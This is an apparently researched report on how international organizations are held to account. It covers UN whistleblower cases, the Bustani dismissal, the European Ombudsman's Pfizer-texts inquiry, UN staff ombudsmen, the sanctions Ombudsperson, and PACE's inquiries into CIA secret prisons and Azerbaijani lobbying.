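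Kompass's superiors objected that he had handed over the boys' names without protecting their identities. This was a serious concern because the boys still lived in a dangerous place and the accused soldiers were armed. Kompass replied that dealing with governments was part of his job and that the abuse had to stop. He refused a request to resign in March 2015. In April the UN put him on leave, and OIOS investigated him.

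He asked the Dispute Tribunal to suspend the decision to put him on leave. On 5 May, less than three weeks after the leave began, a judge suspended it, finding that it appeared unlawful. The tribunal can therefore act quickly when someone asks it to freeze a measure while management reconsiders. Once a full case is under way, however, the statute does not allow temporary orders on appointments, promotions or dismissals.

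The investigation continued after the order. In December 2015 an independent panel under Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court, cleared Kompass of abusing his authority and condemned the UN's failure to respond to the abuse. It also criticised the head of OIOS for how she had opened the investigation. The UN cleared Kompass in January 2016, nine months after it had put him on leave. He resigned that summer, saying that the officials responsible for the failures had escaped punishment. French judges dropped the criminal case in 2018 without charging any soldiers.

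The 2017 policy fills one gap that this case exposed. It protects people who report wrongdoing by peacekeepers who are not under UN command (UN News, *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy*, 2017). But an official in Kompass's position might still struggle to satisfy the rules on going outside the UN. He acted within weeks, so he could not have relied on six months without an official response and would have had to show that he expected retaliation or the destruction of evidence if he used internal channels.

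### James Wasserstrom

James Wasserstrom ran the office in the UN mission in Kosovo that oversaw publicly owned companies. In early 2007 he told OIOS that he suspected senior officials of corruption over a planned power station and coal mine. The mission then decided to close his office. That June, UN police detained him at the border and searched his home and car, and the mission put up a poster with his photograph to keep him out of the building.

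Wasserstrom asked the Ethics Office for protection. It found a prima facie case of retaliation and referred the matter to OIOS, whose investigators concluded that there had been none. The Ethics Office accepted their conclusion in 2008. Wasserstrom challenged that decision, and in June 2012 the Dispute Tribunal ruled that the Ethics Office should not have accepted such a flawed investigation. In 2013 the judge awarded him $65,000, including costs, a small fraction of what he had claimed.

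The Secretary-General appealed, arguing that the Ethics Office was independent and gave only advice, so its conclusions were not decisions of the UN administration. In June 2014 a majority of the Appeals Tribunal agreed and took away the compensation for how the UN had handled the whistleblower's complaint. The legal reasoning is defensible, but it has the perverse result that the more independent an ethics office becomes, the harder it is for a whistleblower to hold the organization responsible for the office's mistakes.

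The current policy confirms that staff cannot challenge the Ethics Office's recommendations before the tribunals, though they can challenge the administration's response. They also cannot take a case like Wasserstrom's to the Ethics Panel, because the panel's alternate chair reviews only decisions that there is no prima facie case. Wasserstrom passed that stage and lost after the investigation.

Staff can challenge the retaliatory decision itself, but they have only 60 days to begin, while the Ethics Office and OIOS may need at least 150 days to reach their findings. An official who waits for those findings before going to court may miss the deadline. She can pursue both routes at once if she knows about this problem and can cope with two sets of proceedings while trying to keep her job.

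### José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects states' chemical facilities. In May 2000 its member states unanimously renewed his appointment for a second four-year term. In March 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained, so the motion fell short of the required two-thirds of all members.

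The United States then called a special session of all member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to seven with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the states present voted to remove him, but abstentions did not count. The official reason for his dismissal was a lack of confidence in him. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani believed the Americans objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have complicated the case for war.

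Bustani depended on a staff tribunal just as a junior official would, though he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* sets out the OPCW's defence. The organization argued that its head was not a staff member, and that its highest political body had made a political decision that no court could review. It also argued that the loss of confidence had put its work at risk, and that Bustani could have sought a remedy through negotiation or arbitration.

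The judges rejected the first argument because the treaty requires the OPCW's head, like other staff, to take no instructions from any government. They also held that they could review the dismissal even though the member states had voted for it. They set it aside on 16 July 2003, the date given by Stanič (2004), reasoning that allowing states to remove an official at will would destroy the independence that international civil servants need. They awarded him his pay for the rest of his term, less any other earnings, and €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he planned to donate to the OPCW's assistance for developing countries.

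Lawyers still disagree about the ruling's scope. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, points out that the ruling can be read as a new direction in the law because it claimed to overturn a decision by the organization's highest political body. The commentary adds that an organization's head is more than an employee. States need a way to remove a head who has become a liability, and a court that dealt only with employment contracts could miss the political reasons for removal. But member states can write grounds and a procedure for dismissal into a treaty or contract beforehand. Bustani argued that the chemical weapons treaty contained neither.

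The judgment came almost 15 months after the vote, and Bustani had not asked for his job back. The OPCW's member states had found a new head within about two months. The United States had achieved its aim despite the ruling, and the organization, funded by all its members, paid the compensation.

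## Ombudsmen for international bodies

Most people with a grievance against an international body do not work for it, so they cannot use its staff tribunal. Many staff would rather settle a dispute than sue. Ombudsmen serve both groups. The title comes from Sweden, whose 1809 constitution created an ombudsman to examine, on parliament's behalf, complaints about officials.

International bodies use the title "ombudsman" for three different jobs. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints from the public about the EU's administration. Ombudsmen in UN organizations confidentially help staff resolve workplace conflicts. The Ombudsperson for the UN Security Council's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list reviews people's requests to be removed from it.

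### The European Ombudsman

The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman after each European election, for a renewable five-year term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the Ombudsman, and only at Parliament's request. Teresa Anjinho, a former deputy ombudsman of Portugal, has held the post since February 2025.

Any EU citizen, resident or registered company can complain to the European Ombudsman, but must contact the institution concerned first. The complaint must allege maladministration, which includes illegality, unfairness, unexplained delay and similar failings. The Ombudsman cannot review the merits of legislation or the rulings of EU judges. She can open inquiries on her own initiative, as she and her predecessors have done into Frontex, the EU's border agency.

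EU institutions must answer the Ombudsman's questions and let her staff inspect their files. Classified documents are harder to obtain, and her office once could not see a report about Europol, the EU's police agency, because the United States objected. If she thinks a complaint is justified, she usually proposes a solution. If that fails, she can formally find maladministration and recommend a remedy, and the institution then has three months to reply.

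An EU institution can refuse the European Ombudsman's recommendation. Her last resort is a special report to the European Parliament, which can add political pressure but cannot make the recommendation binding. In March 2024 Parliament unanimously backed such a report on the Commission's delays in answering requests for documents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*. Complaints about the delays continued in 2025.

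### How often institutions comply

The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025, 54 percent more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Almost two thirds were outside its mandate, often because they concerned national authorities. The office thinks part of the increase came from chatbots that refer people to it, sometimes wrongly. It opened 492 inquiries, about 60 percent of them into the European Commission. Of all inquiries, 35 percent concerned transparency.

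The Ombudsman closed 405 inquiries. In 255 of them, the institution settled the matter or at least partly accepted a solution. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in 74 and maladministration in 17. Inquiries took five months on average, and 15 took more than 18 months.

The latest compliance figures cover cases closed in 2024, because institutions have up to six months to respond to suggestions. Institutions accepted 89 percent of proposed solutions and 78 percent of suggestions for improvement, but only 72 percent of all proposals. The total also includes formal recommendations, so institutions must have accepted fewer than 72 percent of those. The lower rate is unsurprising because a case usually reaches a formal recommendation only when the institution has resisted an easier resolution.

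Institutions comply more readily when doing so places little burden on them. After a complaint about a project in Nairobi, the European Investment Bank agreed to publish environmental and social assessments of high-impact projects outside the EU before its board votes on financing. The EU's asylum agency had released two of 76 documents about migration facilities in Cyprus, and released 64 more after an inquiry. But the Commission would not review the internal procedures that delay its decisions on dangerous chemicals, and it rejected a recommendation to dismiss incomplete applications promptly.

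### The Pfizer messages

In April 2021 the New York Times reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had been exchanging texts and calls with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. The EU was then negotiating its largest vaccine contract. In May, according to heise online's *Pfizergate*, journalist Alexander Fanta asked for the texts. The Commission said it had found none, and Fanta then complained to Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time.

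O'Reilly's staff inspected the file and found that the search had failed because the Commission had asked von der Leyen's private office to look only for documents that met its criteria for registration. Those criteria exclude messages the Commission considers short-lived and unimportant. In January 2022 O'Reilly found maladministration and asked for a proper search. The Commission still produced no text messages, and she closed the case that July without changing her finding.

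Matina Stevi, a New York Times reporter, had meanwhile made her own request. The Commission refused it in November 2022, and she and the newspaper sued. The judgment, the EU General Court's *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), came on 14 May 2025, three years after her request. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. When an institution says it does not hold a document, the court presumes that this is true.
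2. An applicant can rebut the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence that the institution once held the document. Stevi had the article, transcripts of her interviews with von der Leyen and Bourla, and a report in which the EU's Court of Auditors complained that it had received no information on the preliminary negotiations. In his interview, Bourla said that he and von der Leyen had exchanged text messages.
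3. The institution must then give a plausible explanation of why it cannot find the document. The Commission could not tell the judges where it had searched, whether it had checked the president's phone or whether anyone had deleted the messages.

The court annulled the refusal because the Commission had breached its duty of good administration. It also held that institutions cannot make the right of access meaningless by failing to register their documents. The Commission had objected that it could not keep every digital file. The judges did not require this, but they wanted the Commission to explain why messages about vaccine contracts had not been important enough to keep.

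The Commission did not appeal the judgment (Eccles, 2025, *Commission misses deadline to appeal ‘Pfizergate’ judgment*). In July 2025 it made a new decision, again without releasing any messages. It said that it had now searched the president's phone. Fanta had already requested the texts when, according to the Commission, the president's head of cabinet concluded in summer 2021 that they were "short-lived" and needed no follow-up.

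The Ombudsman found within about a year, and at no cost to the complainant, that the search had been inadequate, but the Commission did not have to act on the finding. The court could annul the decision and make the Commission decide again. Through written questions, it also obtained facts that the Commission had not volunteered. For example, the Commission told the judges that it did not deny the exchange of texts, and that its system did not delete texts automatically but people could delete them by hand.

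Neither the Ombudsman nor the court obtained the messages. The judges also left open whether such texts count as documents under the EU's access rules, since they could annul the refusal without deciding that. Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) criticises the judgment for missing a rare chance to update the interpretation of a 25-year-old regulation. The case harmed von der Leyen more politically than legally. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *This is not a text message* (2026), it triggered a motion of censure in the European Parliament, which she survived.

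Another member of the public then complained that the Commission might have deleted the texts after people had asked for them. The European Ombudsman shared this concern in its *Decision in case 2181/2025/MIG on how the European Commission handled requests*, but closed the complaint because it probably could not reconstruct the timeline four years later. It instead pursued the question through a more recent case, about a Signal message that the French president had sent von der Leyen in January 2024 on the EU's trade deal with the Mercosur countries. That message had disappeared too, because someone had activated the app's automatic deletion.

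Anjinho found maladministration in June 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to retain text messages sent by heads of state* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman calls on Commission to keep all future SMS exchanges* reported that she asked the Commission to keep commissioners' future text exchanges with heads of state, prime ministers and ministers for a reasonable time. If the Commission agrees, such messages may still exist when a journalist next requests them. An ombudsman can address future practice in this way better than a court that is reviewing a single refusal.

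### Ombudsmen for UN staff

An ombudsman in a UN organization helps staff resolve workplace disputes but does not investigate anyone or decide who is right. For example, a programme officer who thinks her supervisor is excluding her from meetings can work out her options with the ombudsman in confidence. She might raise the matter herself after coaching, or the ombudsman might offer mediation, in which a neutral person helps both sides look for an agreement. Mediation is voluntary, but it can end in a binding settlement that includes compensation.

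Ombudsmen also report recurring problems to management without naming the people who came to them. This protects those people but limits what the office can do about an abusive manager. If the manager settles quietly with one employee after another, the ombudsman may be the only person who sees the pattern, and can describe it only in general terms.

The most recent study, *Review of the Ombudsman and Mediation function in the United Nations system* (Roscher, 2025), covers 28 organizations. Roscher, an inspector at the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, reviewed documents, sent the organizations a questionnaire, and interviewed 177 people from 22 of them to find out what had changed since a similar review in 2015.

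She found that the number of separate in-house ombudsman offices had risen from seven to ten, and that other organizations had arranged to share one. UN ombudsmen formed their own network in 2019 and agreed on common standards. Organizations with an ombudsman now also let contractors and other non-staff workers use the service, which matters because these workers generally cannot go to the staff tribunals.

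Some large gaps remain. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a workforce of 3,160, has no ombudsman, and a unit in its human resources department handles informal disputes. In most organizations, field staff have no ombudsman where they work, although the 2015 review recommended providing one and most organizations accepted the recommendation. By their own account, organizations accepted 79 percent of all the review's recommendations and implemented 92 percent of those they accepted.

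Roscher was most concerned about independence:

- **Appointment and dismissal.** The head of the organization appoints the ombudsman everywhere and can dismiss him or her everywhere. Staff representatives take part in the selection in nine organizations, but only three formally involve or consult them about a dismissal.
- **Tenure.** Most ombudsmen serve terms of four or five years. The Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization split the term into several contracts, so an ombudsman who annoys management can lose the job at the next renewal. ICAO and the UN's agency for Palestine refugees have no term limits at all.
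- **Appraisal.** Five organizations assess the ombudsman's performance through the ordinary staff system, in which supervisors or senior managers may do the rating.
- **Reporting.** All ten separate offices write an annual report, but only five present it to a governing body. In the others, member states may never learn that staff keep bringing the same complaint.

She recommended that organizations immediately start giving new ombudsmen a single contract for the full term. She also recommended that, by the end of 2027, they involve staff representatives in appointments and dismissals, set term limits and send the annual reports to governing bodies. These reforms are sensible and mostly cheap. Funding is a harder problem, as the UN's refugee agency has downgraded its ombudsman post and the World Health Organization has left key posts vacant.

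Roscher argues that ombudsmen save money by keeping disputes out of court. In 2023 the UN Secretariat's ombudsman received 2,014 requests for help, while the UN Dispute Tribunal received 198 cases from the Secretariat, each costing a flat fee of $14,153. She acknowledges that the caseloads are not entirely comparable, but the difference is weak evidence of savings in any case, because most people who want advice about a difficult boss would never have sued. The 2015 review provides more persuasive evidence. It found that organizations without any informal way to resolve disputes received about twice as many grievances on average, though they may have differed in other ways.

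### The Kadi case and the sanctions Ombudsperson

Every UN member must freeze the assets of the people and groups on the Security Council's ISIL and Al-Qaida list, block arms supplies to them, and bar the listed individuals from travelling. A committee of all 15 Council members manages the list and normally decides by consensus. In its early years, someone who believed the committee had made a mistake had no independent body to turn to and needed a government to take up the case.

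The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 on suspicion of financing Al-Qaida, which he denied. The EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. He could not sue the UN, so he challenged the EU regulation that applied the sanctions. He lost in 2005, but in September 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out Security Council decisions. It found that the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property.

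The ruling meant that European governments might break their obligations to the UN by obeying their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson to make the list fairer and easier to defend. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first to hold the post. At first she could only set out the arguments, and removing a name still required every committee member's agreement. In June 2011 the Council let her make recommendations. If she recommended removing a name, the committee could now keep it only if every member agreed.

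The procedure now has five steps:

1. A listed person or group sends a request to the Ombudsperson. No government needs to support it.
2. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information, mainly from the states that proposed the listing and those where the petitioner lives or holds nationality. This period can grow by two months.
3. Over the next two months, or four with an extension, the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, usually including an interview, and writes a report. The test is whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.
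4. The committee has about a month to consider the report and question the Ombudsperson.
5. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list. If the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep them or one member asks for the case to go to the full Council.

The process takes about nine months without extensions. In the fifth step, a single hostile government can no longer keep someone on the list just by withholding its agreement. Referral to the Council is a loophole, because sanctions stay in force until the Council decides and any permanent member could veto a delisting. But in the office's first decade, the committee never overturned a recommendation to delist, and no member referred one to the Council.

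By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed about 90 cases, and roughly two thirds had ended in delisting. Kadi came off the list this way in October 2012. People with strong cases are more likely to apply, and someone who has left Al-Qaida can succeed even if the original listing was justified, so the high success rate does not mean that most of the list was wrong.

### Secret evidence and an insecure post

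The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to hand over intelligence. More than a dozen states, including Britain, France and Germany, have agreed on arrangements for sharing classified material, but most UN members have not. Even when the Ombudsperson sees such material, the petitioner may not see it, and may have to answer an accusation knowing only its outline.

The test gives governments some reason to cooperate. If a state says that a man financed a bombing but gives the Ombudsperson no supporting evidence, the allegation may not provide a credible basis for keeping him on the list. The test helps the petitioner less when a state shares only the material that hurts him, because the Ombudsperson cannot search the state's files for anything that might help.

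The post is also insecure. The Council has to renew the mandate every few years. The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson in consultation with the committee, and the UN has engaged holders on consultancy contracts. When Catherine Marchi-Uhel left in August 2017, replacing her took almost a year. Her successor, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 after criticising arrangements he thought were incompatible with the office's independence.

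EU judges also found the UN's procedure inadequate when they ruled for Kadi again in July 2013, holding that even with its improvements it did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson is not a judge and cannot award compensation for years of frozen assets. The office also covers only one of the Council's sanctions lists. People on the other lists have to use an administrative contact point, which the Council strengthened in 2024 without giving its recommendations the same force as the Ombudsperson's.

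Political support remains a faster way off the list than a petition to the Ombudsperson. The Council removed Ahmed al-Sharaa, by then Syria's president, in November 2025, and the committee removed the Al-Nusrah Front, the group he had once led, in February 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organization that follows the Council's work. Petitioners without such support, such as a shopkeeper with suspect associates, most need an Ombudsperson.

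### Independence, access and effect

| | European Ombudsman | UN staff ombudsmen | Sanctions Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the holder? | The European Parliament | The head of the organization | The Secretary-General, in consultation with the committee |
| Who can trigger it? | EU citizens, residents and registered companies, or the Ombudsman herself | Staff and other workers | People and groups on the list |
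| What information can it obtain? | EU files, with limits on classified material | Mostly what people choose to say | What states choose to share |
| What can it impose? | Nothing binding | Nothing, though mediation can produce a binding settlement | Delisting, unless the committee or Council prevents it |
| How long does it take? | Five months on average | No fixed time | About nine months, or 13 with extensions |
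| Who can overrule or abolish it? | Institutions can refuse its proposals; abolition would require a treaty change | Management can ignore its advice and the organization can close it | The committee by consensus, or the Council, which can also end the mandate |

The European Ombudsman has the most secure position and the best access to files, but the sanctions Ombudsperson has more effect on the outcome, despite a weaker contract and no right to see evidence. This is mainly because the Ombudsperson's recommendation to lift sanctions takes effect unless the sanctions committee agrees to reject it, whereas a complainant to the European Ombudsman gets nothing if the Commission ignores the recommendation.

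That rule would be hard to apply to most other complaints. Sanctions can lapse on a set date without anyone's cooperation, but somebody in the organization has to act to search for missing messages, make a payment or change a slow procedure. The rule suits decisions that restrict a person or grant a permission, where the organization's power depends on a measure that can expire.

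## What international parliamentary assemblies can do and have done

The European Ombudsman's last resort is a report to the European Parliament. Few other international organizations have a parliament that could do much with such a report. If they have a parliamentary body, it usually consists of national politicians who meet a few times a year and pass non-binding resolutions.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, or PACE, is one of the oldest and most active of these bodies. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its governing body is the Committee of Ministers, in which every government has a seat. The Assembly has 306 members, all drawn from national parliaments, and usually meets for four week-long sessions a year. Each country sends between two and 18 members, depending on its population, and they must reflect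 the balance of parties at home, according to europewatchdog.info's *The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE)*. This gives opposition politicians a voice in the Assembly that they do not have in the Committee of Ministers.

### What the Assembly can decide

Most of the Assembly's work goes into reports. A group of members proposes a subject, and a committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to investigate it and draft a text. The whole Assembly then debates and votes on the text. A resolution expresses the Assembly's position. A recommendation goes to the Committee of Ministers, which must reply but can decline to act.

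The Assembly also has some powers with immediate effect, which PACE's *The powers of the Assembly* describes:

- **Elections.** It elects the Council of Europe's Secretary General, its Commissioner for Human Rights and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. Each state proposes three candidates for judge, and the Assembly can demand a new list if it does not consider all three fully qualified.
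- **Admission.** No state can join without its approval. After 1989 it used this veto to obtain promises from eastern European countries, such as ending the death penalty.
- **Credentials.** It approves every national delegation each January and can refuse to seat one.

Members of PACE can challenge a delegation's credentials on procedural grounds, such as too few women, or on substantive grounds. Civil.ge's *Georgian Delegation Credentials Challenged at PACE Opening* (2025) quotes the substantive grounds, including a "serious violation of the basic principles" of the Council of Europe and a persistent failure to honour obligations. A procedural challenge needs the support of ten members from five delegations, as the presiding member explained at a January 2026 sitting (PACE, 2026).

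That threshold is low enough to allow some odd challenges. In 2026 a Polish member challenged the Austrian delegation over its gender balance, and an Austrian from the same political group challenged how Poland had chosen its delegation. The rules committee pointed out that seven of the 12 Austrians were women, and the Assembly approved both delegations.

### Weak control over the Council of Europe itself

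The Assembly directs nearly all these powers at states. It also reports on outside organizations, including the UN, NATO and FIFA, but it has much less control over the Council of Europe, to which it belongs. The Committee of Ministers adopts the Council's budget. Assembly members can question the Secretary General, as they did in June 2018 about his meeting with a former Azerbaijani ambassador who had alleged corruption. He told them to stop making "political theatre" of the matter, according to the Council of Europe's *Secretary General*.

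That Secretary General was Thorbjørn Jagland, a former Norwegian prime minister whom the Assembly had elected twice. In February 2026 Norwegian investigators asked the Council of Europe to lift his immunity so they could examine allegations of aggravated corruption connected with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. In a 2014 email, while in office, Jagland asked for Epstein's help financing an apartment in Oslo, according to The Star's *Council of Europe strips former head of immunity over Epstein probe* (2026). He has denied visiting Epstein's private island.

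The Council of Europe announced on 11 February that the Committee of Ministers had waived Jagland's immunity. Alain Berset, his successor but one as Secretary General, had already ordered an internal inquiry, and he asked the organization's internal oversight directorate to examine whether it had missed anything. In April, 33 Assembly members proposed a resolution, *A strong response to the Epstein files* (Hispán, Begic and colleagues, 2026). They wanted the Assembly to study the wider implications and "support" the inquiries that Norway and the secretariat were already conducting, but they did not propose that it investigate what Jagland had done in office. The Assembly, which had chosen Jagland, left the examination of his conduct to governments, prosecutors and the secretariat.

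### Dick Marty's search for secret prisons

In November 2005 the Washington Post reported that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had held terrorism suspects in secret prisons in eastern European democracies. At the White House's request, the newspaper did not name the countries, but Human Rights Watch, an NGO, identified Poland and Romania. The Assembly's legal affairs committee gave the investigation to its chairman, Dick Marty, a Swiss senator and former prosecutor.

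Marty could not summon witnesses, demand documents or search a building, and he had one staff member working specifically on the case. He used three sources of information:

1. He sent questions to governments. Some did not reply, and others sent formal answers that avoided the questions.
2. He analysed thousands of flight records, some of them from international air traffic control authorities, to reconstruct the routes of aircraft working for the CIA.
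3. He interviewed people in confidence. His committee authorised him to promise anonymity, and his team spoke to more than 30 current or former members of US and European intelligence services, including contractors. He used a claim only if independent sources confirmed it.

His first report, in June 2006, described a "spider's web" of flights and detention sites and accused 14 European countries of colluding with the CIA. The evidence that Poland and Romania had hosted prisons was strong but not yet conclusive. The Assembly endorsed the findings in a resolution that avoided naming the 14 countries, according to RFE/RL's *Europe* (2006).

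On 6 September 2006 President George W. Bush confirmed that the secret detention programme existed, but did not say where the prisons had been. Marty's representative happened to be in Washington that day and received an off-the-record briefing. People involved in the programme then began to talk more openly.

By June 2007, Marty had enough evidence to treat the prisons in Poland and Romania as established fact in *Secret detentions and illegal transfers of detainees* (Marty, 2007). His sources said Poland had held the detainees the CIA considered most sensitive, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Romania had held detainees of lower intelligence value until the second half of 2005. CIA officers ran the prisons alone, while local personnel guarded the outer perimeter without knowing who was inside. Marty concluded that the countries' highest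 authorities had still known about the CIA's illegal activities on their territory, and he named three current and former presidents.

### The part played by NATO's secrecy rules

Marty also wanted to know how so many governments had kept the programme secret for years. He thought much of the explanation was that NATO members had agreed on 4 October 2001 to eight measures the United States requested after the 11 September attacks. The two most important to his case were blanket permission for military flights connected with counter-terrorism and access to ports and airfields.

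Under international aviation law, a host country cannot board or inspect another state's military or other official aircraft. As a safeguard, such aircraft normally need express permission to enter the country. Blanket permission removed that safeguard, so a CIA plane that officials classified as being on military duty could land, move a prisoner and leave without an inspection.

NATO also requires its members to protect classified information, and it expected applicant countries to pass suitable secrecy laws. Marty argued that this made NATO an attractive cover for the CIA, because the rules kept documents from the host countries' parliaments and judges as well. The United States made a separate agreement on the prisons with each host country, and Marty never saw the texts.

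Marty tried to see NATO's decisions of 4 October. NATO's legal adviser replied that they were in a classified "decision sheet", and when Marty offered to treat it as confidential, the adviser told him he would need a security clearance. The adviser also mentioned that NATO had told the public about "some of" the decisions. Marty inferred that NATO members had agreed to further measures in secret, and his American sources confirmed this.

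That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the unpublished decisions concerned prisons, or that every government that accepted them knew how the CIA would use them. Even if NATO had nothing to hide about prisons, it would probably have refused to show military decisions to a Swiss senator who had no security clearance. Marty's account of how the CIA used the flight permissions is therefore better supported than his claim that all NATO members had knowingly accepted rules open to such abuse.

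### Denials, and what later came out

The Polish and Romanian governments denied all the allegations. Polish officials criticised Marty for not visiting the alleged prison, and he answered that they had not replied to his questions and that anyone capable of running such a place could also clean it. PACE's *Twenty-Third sitting* (2007) records that the Polish senator Urszula Gacek called his report "a piece of fiction" in the Assembly's debate on 27 June 2007. Of the states involved, only Bosnia and Herzegovina and Canada, which has observer status, fully acknowledged responsibility for unlawful transfers. Germany and Italy cited state secrecy to resist inquiries at home.

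Some critics had a better argument, which concerned Marty's evidence. Franco Frattini, the EU's justice commissioner, complained that Marty relied on anonymous witnesses, according to Swissinfo's *Marty slams “wall of silence” over CIA jails*. Marty replied that his sources could face charges of high treason if he named them. Pieter Omtzigt, a Dutch member who spoke for the largest centre-right group, supported the report but said secret testimony could not provide full proof. He wanted hearings under oath, which the Assembly had no power to hold.

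The European Court of Human Rights and the US Senate provided fuller proof. In December 2012 the court ruled that Macedonia had handed Khaled El-Masri, an innocent German citizen, to the CIA. In July 2014 it found that Poland had hosted a CIA prison and had failed to protect two detainees from torture there. The judges heard Marty as an expert in the Polish case, and they also ruled against Poland for not cooperating with the court.

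That December the Senate's intelligence committee published the summary of its own investigation. The committee's staff had worked from more than six million pages of CIA records, which Marty could not have obtained. The summary replaced the names of host countries with colours, but its dates and details of transfers helped outsiders match the colours to countries. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, one of the presidents Marty had named, acknowledged the day after publication that Poland had let the CIA use a site, though he denied having agreed to torture. In May 2018 the European Court ruled against Romania and Lithuania as well.

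Marty had therefore been right about both countries but wrong about some details. He thought prisoners were held in Poland between 2003 and 2005, while the court found that the prison there operated from December 2002 to September 2003. He also believed that Romania received only less important prisoners, but it had held Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, the alleged organiser of the bombing of the warship USS Cole. He had no evidence about Lithuania. NATO was not a party to these cases, so the judgments did not settle what its members had agreed to in 2001.

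Marty needed 19 months to identify the two host countries, and the victims of the Polish prison had to wait another seven years for a judgment. Unlike the Assembly, the court could award them compensation. But the Assembly's inquiry, which had no legal powers, had given judges, prosecutors and journalists a starting point. It probably worked because Marty was an experienced and cautious investigator and because intelligence officers were beginning to fear that others would tell the story first, and an assembly cannot count on either condition.

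### How Azerbaijan bought friends in the Assembly

Azerbaijan joined the Council of Europe in 2001 and promised reforms. Some years later, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly appointed Christoph Strässer, a German social democrat, to report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners. Azerbaijan repeatedly refused him a visa. He finished the report anyway and concluded that the government was using the courts to silence its critics. On 23 January 2013 the Assembly rejected his report by 125 votes to 79, with 20 abstentions, according to Panorama.am's *Fresh claims of Azerbaijan vote-rigging at European human rights body* (2017). The Assembly adopted a separate report on Azerbaijan's progress by Pedro Agramunt of Spain and Joseph Debono Grech of Malta.

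The European Stability Initiative (ESI), a research group in Berlin, had described months earlier how Azerbaijan won over Assembly members with gifts and money, a practice it named "caviar diplomacy". The Assembly did little about this for years. Then Italian prosecutors opened a case against Luca Volontè, a former Italian member, on suspicion of accepting more than €2 million from Azerbaijani politicians. Italian television reported on the affair in November 2016, and many national delegations demanded an investigation. By January 2017 Agramunt was the Assembly's president, and that month its leadership agreed to commission an outside investigation.

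The investigators were two former judges of the European Court of Human Rights, Nicolas Bratza and Elisabet Fura, and a French investigating judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière. They could not compel anyone to testify. According to OC Media, a news site covering the Caucasus, six current and former members did not supply the written statements the investigators requested, and seven, including Agramunt and Volontè, refused to attend hearings.

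The Independent Investigation Body (2018) published its findings in April 2018:

- Several members and former members had broken the Assembly's ethical rules in favour of Azerbaijan. The investigators could not establish that they all belonged to one organised operation.
- There was a "strong suspicion" that some had engaged in corruption, and several former members had lobbied for pay in breach of the code of conduct.
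- Most of the gifts they could trace were small courtesies, and they found no proof that anyone had given them in return for a particular act.
- The Assembly's main weakness was the opaque way it appointed people to important positions, including rapporteurs and the members of the committee that monitors states' promises.

The last finding is the most useful for judging other assemblies. A government that wants a mild report can try to get a friendly rapporteur appointed instead of bribing a majority, because most members will never look closely at the evidence. Reversing the Strässer vote, however, would have required 24 members to change sides, and nobody has shown that Azerbaijan bought that many. Some members may have voted no out of party loyalty or because they disliked having a special rapporteur for a single country.

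Agramunt resigned as president in October 2017, shortly before a vote on removing him. After the report, the Assembly imposed sanctions on implicated members and former members, and the Council of Europe permanently banned some of Azerbaijan's lobbyists from its premises. A Milan court sentenced Volontè to four years in prison in January 2021 (*Italian lawmaker handed 4-year jail term for taking bribes from Azerbaijan*, 2021). An appeal court later ended the case because too much time had passed, according to *Luca Volontè*, an encyclopedia entry that cites Corriere della Sera. Two former German members were on trial in March 2025, according to *Respect for the rule of law and the fight against corruption* (Schwabe, 2025). Schwabe, a German member of the Assembly, knew of little action against the Azerbaijanis who had offered the money.

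The Assembly now has clearer rules on gifts, lobbying and conflicts of interest, and it publishes members' declarations of interests online. But between the end of the affair and Schwabe's report, the rules committee decided only one case under the code of conduct. It found that Rosianne Cutajar, a Maltese member, had committed a serious breach by failing to declare an interest in a debate about the murder of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. Cutajar had already left the Assembly, so the committee could do little to penalize her.

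Schwabe proposed that the committee be able to pursue former members and ask a panel of former European Court judges to establish the facts. The committee would still make the final decision, so politicians would continue to judge their colleagues. The Assembly evidently adopted at least part of his plan, because the committee now has the new name he proposed.

### Russia and the cost of excluding a member

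Refusing to seat or hear a delegation is the Assembly's strongest sanction against a state, but a large state can retaliate, as Russia did. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia boycotted the Assembly, and from 2017 it also refused to pay its €33 million share of the Council of Europe's annual budget. It threatened to leave the Council if it could not take part in the election of a new Secretary General in June 2019.

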